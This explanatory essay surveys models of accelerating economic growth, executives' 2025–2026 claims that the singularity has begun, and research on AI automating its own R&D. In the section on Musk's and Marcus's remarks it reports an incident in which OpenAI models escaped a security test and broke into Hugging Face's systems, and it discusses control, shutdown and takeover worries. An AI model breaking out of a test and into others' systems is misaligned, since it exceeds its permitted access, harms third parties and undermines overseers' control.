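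Other things rose along with population, so he compared regions of different sizes at the same date. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the ice age, rising seas cut the land routes between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when Columbus's voyages had begun to reconnect them.

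| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | – |

The four inhabited regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had neither, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included as a fifth region.

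The model gets the order right but predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The regions also differed in ways other than size, since most large domesticable animals lived in the Old World and people settled the Americas much later than Eurasia. The comparison is good evidence that small, isolated populations invent less, but it is little help in determining whether p was 2.

### Hanson's sequence of growth eras

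*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes the acceleration of economic growth over the past two million years as a few eras of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than as a smooth curve. Hanson fitted two versions of this model to 54 estimates of world output. One adds the eras together, while the other, which he prefers, lets a new era either replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly.

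| Era | Doubling time, eras added | Doubling time, eras blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if there is one | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

To estimate how fast the economy would grow in the next era, Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In the blended version, each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so in the next era the economy would double in about two weeks. The other version also has two smaller jumps, which make its range wide. The estimate therefore depends on whether early industry counts as a separate era.

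The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as earlier ones, it would end as early as 1963 or as late as 2162, depending on which of Hanson's methods is used. The May 2000 version concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the later wording, which says that it "could see" one.

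The eras fit the data much better than a single hyperbola does, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10%. This is expected, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. A fairer test is to fit each version only to figures up to 1900 and compare its prediction with what happened next. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, while the added version predicts 35-fold growth and the blended version only 22-fold.

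The blended version has also predicted growth poorly. In it, the industrial era overtakes the farming era in 2020, halfway through a long transition, which implies that world output should by then have been growing by about 5.5% a year and accelerating. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. This doesn't rule out a new era, but it weakens the estimate of two weeks, which comes from this version.

### Roodman's median date of 2047

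Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a smooth curve but added random shocks that push output up or down at every moment. Because the growth rate in his model depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE.

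Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output that start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year, in 1990 prices) and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The best fit has p at 1.55. Bellina and colleagues fitted a curve equivalent to p = 1.5 to output since the year 700. Starting from 2019, his median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gave an earlier estimate of 2052, plus or minus ten years.

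In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That number assumes the model is right, and his own checks suggest it isn't. In a post for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, he describes refitting the model to only the data before each date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. If the model were right, the results would fall evenly across its range of forecasts. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier record suggested, while recent growth has been slower.

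The gap has since widened. On a smooth curve with p at 1.55 and a singularity in 2047, world output grows by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, and by nearly 9% in 2026. Actual output has risen by somewhat more than a fifth since 2019, and the International Monetary Fund puts world growth in both 2024 and 2025 at a little over 3%.

The model forecasts such fast growth because its forecast depends only on the economy's size, not on its recent growth rate. With the same p but a starting growth rate of 3.3%, the singularity would come in about 55 years, in the early 2080s. Even that date assumes that growth starts accelerating again now.

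Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. He also simulated an economy that uses up its natural resources as it grows. It took off in the same way and then collapsed.

### Early guesses, sudden jumps and steady growth

All of these fits rely on figures that nobody recorded at the time. DeLong (1998) compiled the output series that Hanson used, largely from population estimates. Where income records didn't exist, he inferred income from population growth rates, using a relationship that, according to Hanson (2000), held from about 1850 to 1950. The early output figures therefore mostly restate population estimates, which are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates most of this work uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well,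 not often."

Kremer's partial answer is that an estimate of a prehistoric population could be several times too high or too low, but the growth rate must have been tiny, because there were still only a few million people after hundreds of thousands of years. The overall acceleration is therefore not in doubt. But the data can't show whether growth sped up steadily between the first farms and the first factories or stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

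Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) that jumps in the growth rate are at least as plausible as steady acceleration. Radiocarbon dates suggest that populations in several regions began growing distinctly faster when they took up farming. If farming and industry were separate events with separate causes, the past gives no basis for predicting when a third jump would happen.

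Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Garfinkel had mostly asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means p = 2, but any p above 1 leads to a singularity. Roodman also thought that a series of jumps might lead to one too. If each era is a hundred times faster than the last, an era with a doubling time of weeks could soon give way to one with a doubling time of hours, and the dates of the jumps would still converge. But he accepted that growth might have come in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them.

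The other main objection is that the richest economies have stopped accelerating. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the growth rate has shown no strong trend up or down. Roodman answers that economists have no convincing theory of why growth should be so steady. Standard models produce constant growth because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has suggested that steady population growth keeps that rate constant, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at about the same rate.

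Jones's theory can still be right despite this, because rich countries made up for it by moving a growing share of their workers into research. If so, however, the steady growth was temporary, because no country can keep raising that share forever. Without some new source of researchers, growth should slow.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus tested present-day statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. He published the tests in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", which appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. He was looking for a sharp acceleration in growth driven by computers and AI, which would occur only if information could easily replace other goods and inputs. Such substitution should be visible in the data before growth itself accelerates.

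| What should happen first | Why | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on information goods | As these get cheaper, people buy so much more that total spending on them rises | No general shift of this kind |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Better machines raise output per worker | No; it had slowed |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Machines do more of the work | Yes, but slowly |
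| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Firms switch to the input whose price is falling fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Extra machines no longer run short of workers | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Each remaining worker has far more equipment | No |

Most of the tests were negative. Where a trend was moving toward the threshold, it was so gradual that reaching it would take roughly a century. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that Nordhaus did not distinguish between growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date and growth that is merely very fast. The distinction hardly matters for these tests, because both kinds of growth would show up in the same statistics.

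Capital's share of income is the least reliable sign, because it can rise without automation if a few large companies gain the power to charge more. The tests also assume that an explosion would build gradually. If firms still need people until AI can handle nearly every part of a job, the figures could look normal until shortly before growth took off. Nordhaus's data predate today's language models, so his results are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

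### AI as labour that investment can buy

In suggesting that AI could restore the loop from people to ideas, Scott Alexander treats AI as labour that money can buy. Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy shows why this matters with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. The first generation invests enough to add one unit of each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input, raising each from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If labour can't grow with investment, as in a country with a stable population, the acceleration is weaker or disappears.

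Tom Davidson applied this argument to AI in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, published in 2021 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, because more capital produces more output, which funds more capital. He counted growth as explosive at 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

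In a hypothetical economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses a tenth of its machines to wear each year, $100 of machines would have to produce $160 of output annually for the economy to grow by 30% a year. At present, $100 of capital accompanies roughly $30 of annual output, and people do much of the work. AI that could do a skilled worker's job on cheap hardware might reach $160. Factories, power stations and houses produce far less than that for each $100 invested, so an economy that still needed a lot of them would grow more slowly.

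In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the debate in their paper Explosive Growth from AI Automation. They gave three reasons to expect an explosion: an AI workforce would restore the old feedback between output and ideas, it could expand very quickly, and automating many jobs in a short period would itself raise output greatly. They also considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that much confidence either way was unjustified.

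### If half of all tasks became free

The most important objection is that whatever AI can't do may limit output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and makes 100 units a day. Half the workers design the product and half install it in people's homes, and every unit needs both. If AI does all the design instantly and at no cost, the installers still can't work any faster.

If the designers leave, the firm still makes 100 units, because it has no more installers than before. If they all retrain as installers, it makes 200. Free labour of unlimited quality in half of all tasks therefore produces a single doubling of output. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes free and the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

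This strict case assumes that customers can't make do with more design and less installation, though usually they can to some extent. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when design and installation are needed in fixed proportions and higher when one can replace the other.

| Elasticity between the free half and the rest | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the rest |
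|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. A doubling spread over 20 years adds about 3.5% a year, which would roughly double the present world growth rate. A doubling over three years would add 26% a year, but only for those three years. Ten years of growth at 30% a year would multiply output by almost fourteen, and in the strict case AI would have to take over 93% of all work to achieve that.

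Something like the 50% case has already happened. About half of American workers farmed in 1880, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and the former farm workers moved to other jobs. The change took well over a century, so the doubling in the strict case would have added only about half a percentage point a year to growth. Growth stayed steady while machines took over the work.

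Supporters of explosive growth reply that farm machinery couldn't do the jobs that farm workers moved into. An AI that could do almost any job, with robots for the physical ones, could also do the new jobs people moved into, so the fraction still to be automated would keep shrinking. As f approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − f) grows without limit. The farming example is therefore good evidence about AI that can do half of all work but weak evidence about AI that can do all of it.

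Later replies have mostly disagreed about how near f is to 1 and how quickly it will rise. In The Simple Macroeconomics of AI (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with under 5% of tasks and raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total. His method multiplies the share of tasks by the average saving on each, so it can't produce an explosion unless the share becomes large. Models have improved a great deal since the studies he relied on, and his estimate of the share now looks low. In Past Automation and Future A.I., Jones and Christopher Tonetti accept that full automation could make growth explode, but argue that "weak links", the tasks hardest to automate, could hold it back for a long time.

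World growth of a little over 3% shows that no explosion has reached the whole economy, but faster world growth would be a late sign of one. In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano described an automated sector that doubles every year or two inside an otherwise normal economy. If such a sector started at 0.1% of world output and doubled every year while everything else grew by 3%, it would add a tenth of a percentage point to world growth in its first year, too little to notice. After seven years it would make up about 9% of the economy and add 9 points a year. Few sectors have kept doubling for that long, because they run short of customers, materials or skilled workers. An early test of the AI version of the claim is therefore whether heavily automated industries keep growing at that pace once they are large enough to face those limits.

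## Declarations by AI executives in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Some heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity had started while world output was still growing by only about 3% a year. They meant a change in AI itself, which could come years before it showed in economic statistics. Few of them defined "singularity", so the third column of the table gives the sense that best fits each speaker's remarks.

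| Date | Speaker and statement | Apparent meaning | Evidence or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: "the takeoff has started" | An early form of a feedback loop | Scientists' reported productivity; AI used in AI research |
| 23 March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia: artificial general intelligence (AGI) is effectively here | A high level of capability | Podcast interview |
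| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: "foothills of the singularity" | Noticeable change, with the threshold still ahead | AI agents |
| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX: "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear | Recent AI advances, including an escape from a test |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman: "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A high level of capability | AI that had seemed very improbable ten years earlier |
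| 22 November 2026 | Musk: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | A high level of capability | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

### Altman's gentle takeoff

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that the result was less weird than it should have been. He expected the change to keep feeling ordinary. People who marvel when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, he argued, soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became "wildly abundant".

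He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But an exponential curve has no distinct point where growth takes off, so his claim that progress has passed a threshold needs evidence other than the curve's shape.

Altman's argument rests mainly on AI's use in research. He reported hearing from scientists that they were two or three times more productive than before AI, and he thought that using AI to speed up AI research might matter more than any other use of the technology. He wrote that if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Those speeds are ten and 120 times normal. The scientists' estimate, if it is right and applies to all of their work, amounts to two or three years of research in a year.

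A single jump of that size would speed up progress but would not keep it accelerating. In the American economy, research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so tripling every researcher's output would make up for roughly 20 years of that decline. After that, growth would slow again unless the multiplier kept rising. Altman gave no earlier figure for the multiplier to compare with this one.

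Altman wrote that using today's tools to find ideas for better AI was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without people, but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the terms used for Good's argument, people were still part of the loop. Altman also described two other loops. In the first, AI earns money that pays for more data centres. This was already happening in 2025, but it speeds up AI by adding money and chips, so it can't show that AI's own work is causing the acceleration. In the second, robots might one day build more robots, but nobody had yet built robots that could do this.

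The essay also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". That has held up well, since AI helped settle famous mathematical problems that year. But the forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it could come true even if progress continued without accelerating.

### Musk, Hassabis and Huang

Musk has made the claim most often. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* mentions a similar declaration in January 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces others back to 2017. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk's post of 22 July replied to another about recent advances in AI. Those advances included an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam)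 describes Musk as endorsing Altman's view, but Altman's podcast interview came out three days after Musk's post.

Musk went further in November, announcing that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He was replying to a post by the commentator Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof he had developed with the company's Claude model. Musk didn't say which system he considered superintelligent. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a second-hand account on the forum Free Republic, reports that Musk had also welcomed readers to the singularity over a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software.

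Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, even though superintelligence had supposedly arrived. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good answer to the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything, but a weaker one to Good's argument, because a machine could design better AI without being able to drive.

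Hassabis chose his words more carefully. He closed Google's developer conference in May with the "foothills" line, and he told Albergotti that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" beforehand (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, 2026). The next day, speaking about the newest agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), he said "we can start feeling it now" (Telecomlive, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ remarks on AI at I/O*, 2026). But Parekh's *AI* (2026) quotes an Axios report in which he called those agents a "practice run" for AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

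At an event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said that people would realise in ten years' time that they had been standing in the foothills. Foothills come before the mountain, so he was not saying that the singularity had begun. He also expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. That is a forecast of very fast change, and the agents he mentioned are evidence only that AI has become useful enough for people to notice. In February he had predicted a "renaissance" after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026).

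Shivam reports that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. In January, Huang had said that no researcher had "any reasonable ability to create god AI", by which he meant a system that fully understands language, molecules, proteins and physics (TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer*). The two statements are consistent if his standard for AGI is much lower than his standard for "god AI". Neither is about a singularity, because a machine could match people without improving itself.

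His later dismissal may have been narrower than some headlines suggested. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI "made up". *黄仁勋再批AI已拥有自主意识论* (宪瑞, 2026) reports that he was answering a question from Axios about consciousness only. In September he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. He may well think that AI has reached human level and will remain an ordinary, controllable product.

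### The podcast remark of July 2026

Altman's statement on the Relentless podcast drew far more attention than his essay had, although he explained it less. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the quoted words are vaguer. He said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment "at the lunch table" a decade earlier, though nobody took the conversations very seriously, and that it had now come. On that reading, the singularity is the period in which AI does things people once thought were far off.

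This would match the gradual process he described in 2025, but it makes the claim very hard to test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. Shivam quotes him pointing to Altman's remark a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI isn't expected to do even that much until 2028, it can't have taken over its own development in 2026. Altman had also predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030, which also puts Vinge's threshold in the future. Russell's argument refutes the claim that the loop is complete, but not the weaker claim that it has begun, which is all Altman implied by the word "larval".

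### Proofs, agents and the pace of releases

The Riemann proof is the most impressive single piece of evidence offered for these declarations. The hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that such a check can't confirm that the theorem stated in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers seemed likely to need weeks, but they took a day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines.

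Claude worked with Alpöge, who started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relied on a technique that fails for whole numbers. By his account, he replaced the technique with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. He wrote that the model "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it. This is close to Vinge's prediction that people would find advances harder to follow.

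A single proof can't show whether the growth rate is rising. That would take a series of results, graded by difficulty, over several periods of equal length. Even then, a burst of solved problems could be misleading, because mathematics has a large stock of old open questions. When AI first becomes good enough for a certain kind of problem, many of them may be solved within months, and the rate would then drop once the reachable ones ran out. In July, for example, mathematicians had confirmed a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of another Anthropic model. Two famous results in five months are strong evidence that AI has become very good at mathematics, but they are little evidence of how fast it is improving. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) also points out that even a confirmed proof does not establish general superintelligence or unlimited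 self-improvement.

The same limit applies to agents, which are becoming more independent. James Barrat, a writer who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that the Hugging Face breach showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Such a breach is evidence about control, but showing that control is getting worse would require knowing whether these failures are becoming harder to stop or more frequent for the same amount of use.

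Supporters of Altman's claim also cited the pace of new models. Shivam, using figures compiled by Forbes, reports that 444 days passed between Anthropic's releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. Its next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that took 73 days. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. Had that continued, the following gaps would have been 29 days, 12 days, 5 days and so on, and infinitely many releases would have fit into the next seven weeks. Instead the gap in 2026 has averaged about 60 days, so the series looked hyperbolic for three steps and then nearly levelled off. Release frequency is also a poor measure of progress, since a company can split the same improvement into more releases.

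Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of how much research their models do are more relevant than any of this, but the executives did not rely on them in these statements.

### Bostrom's event horizon and Marcus's definitions

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, took up Altman's 2025 image of an event horizon. He told Business Insider that someone falling into a black hole would "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, while "everything still seems the same as before". People might likewise cross into the singularity without noticing.

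The comparison with a black hole's horizon counters the argument that the singularity can't have begun because life still feels normal. But it isn't evidence that the singularity has begun, since life would feel equally normal if the horizon were decades away. An astronaut who wouldn't notice crossing the horizon could still calculate its location from the black hole's mass. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for AI, but researchers can estimate whether AI's contribution to its own development is large enough to sustain an acceleration.

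Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn from one job to the next. He compared working with one to having a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) similarly objects that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. This is a serious handicap for an AI doing research, since human researchers improve through years of failed experiments, but it may not be decisive. A model that never learns after its release could still help train a better successor, which could help train the next.

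Marcus's complaint was that none of the speakers had defined the term. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several definitions in turn:

- If the singularity means growth beyond human control, people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and a human at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.
- If it means that people merge with computers, as Kurzweil expects, they plainly haven't.
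- If it means that nobody can see into the future any more, he doubted that this had happened either.
- If it means a machine far beyond any human, as Good described, AI could do at most two of the ten demanding tasks he had listed for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

He added that companies which had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

The exercise shows how much depends on the definition, and Marcus is right on most of these. His point about control is the weakest. Being able to switch a system off is enough only if people notice in time that they should, and he conceded that AI was already poorly controlled. The rehiring is good evidence that AI can't yet do many whole jobs, but it doesn't show whether AI's improvement is speeding up. None of his tests measured the rate of improvement, and his count of tasks dates from July, four months before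 the Riemann proof. He thought superintelligence would probably not come this decade, and he called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. But Good's loop doesn't require machines to have their own desires, and it would work just as well if people told each machine to design a better one.

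### What the speakers stood to gain

When Altman spoke in July, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Hassabis closed a product launch with his line. Alpöge released his proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though he called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation (Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*). Investors pay more for a company that may be about to build superintelligence, so all of these companies gained from the attention. After the 2025 essay, Marcus compared Altman's growing promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company collapsed when its technology was found not to work (Futurism's *Gary's Jawed*).

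The people who deny that anything dramatic is happening have interests as well. In September Huang said AI leaders who warned of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). But his own company, Nvidia, sells the chips AI runs on, and 宪瑞 suspects he plays down the danger because he fears strict American regulation. When an interviewer asked about Nvidia's commercial interest, Huang replied that its success depended on safe products (Ekonomist, *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek*). Marcus has a public bet and a long record as a sceptic to defend.

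Executives' interest in a claim is a reason to discount it when outsiders can't check it. This applies to Altman's report of scientists who are two or three times more productive and to his unsupported announcement that the moment has come. It doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, because a computer checked it and the result would have been the same on any date. Executives also see models months before release, so their testimony has some value, especially when it goes against their interest. Altman's admission that self-improvement was still "larval" therefore deserves more weight than his podcast remark.

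### Altman's statements of November and December 2026

Neither Altman nor Musk appears to have withdrawn his claim, but Altman's emphasis has changed. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his warning that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman and Brockman proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and allowing them to rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

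That proposal makes sense only if superintelligence has not yet escaped control and companies can still choose how quickly to approach it. It is compatible with a gentle singularity that has already begun, but not with a runaway one. Altman also said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, also described the danger as still to come. On the day Musk announced superintelligence, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that could improve itself without constraint.

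The next day, 1 December, Altman made a claim about the rate of progress, which is easier to test than either of his declarations. Speaking at an Amazon conference, he said that AI progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027 (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026)). In support, he recalled that at the start of the year people used models for some coding but seldom to build entire applications, and that few expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. This comparison of January with December can show that AI improved over the year, but showing that it improved faster than before would also require the gain over 2025, measured on the same scale.

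## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Altman's forecast that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027 could come true just because companies spend more. I. J. Good made a stronger assumption in 1965, that AI's own research can keep speeding up progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that this is possible and may be close. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite.

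They concentrate on software, which includes training methods, data and code. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as it has one.

### From more researchers to faster growth

Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). In one test, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second, they estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including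 what now serves customers.

Twenty million researchers could still achieve little if good ideas were running out. To weigh one effect against the other, the paper uses an equation from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = cE^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs for a given job. E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a research staff of fixed size produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

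Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the quality of the software. If a model becomes twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so E = kA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = ck^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the standard growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when p is above 1, that is, when λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, is exponential when r equals 1, and gradually slows when r is below 1.

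The step from A to E is exact only if software progress makes AI cheaper to run. Progress can also make AI cheaper to train, in which case a company gets a more capable model instead of more copies. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the number rises in proportion to A. This could be too low, because many mediocre researchers may never match one genius. Ord remarks that such a model describes an explosion in labour but does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

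### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

Even if λ and β are unknown, their ratio r = λ/β can be calculated from past growth rates. The percentage growth rate of software efficiency, A, is cE^λ A^(−β), where E is research effort. For that rate to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If research effort doubled every year while software efficiency doubled every eight months, r would be 1.5.

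Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

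Even these wide ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models took from computer vision. Chan and colleagues note that omitting those fields could bias r in either direction, depending on whether they grew faster or slower than language research. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of progress for each field and had to assume that it was constant. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have depended on larger machines. If so, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed number of chips.

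They also tried a more direct method, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, the company's staff had grown about 2.3-fold, its computing power 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96. This method measures the resources an AI company used instead of counting papers, but it ignores the ideas that OpenAI took from outside. Including academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, would raise r. The estimate is also so close to 1 that a small error in any of the growth rates would put it above 1.

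### What the central estimates imply

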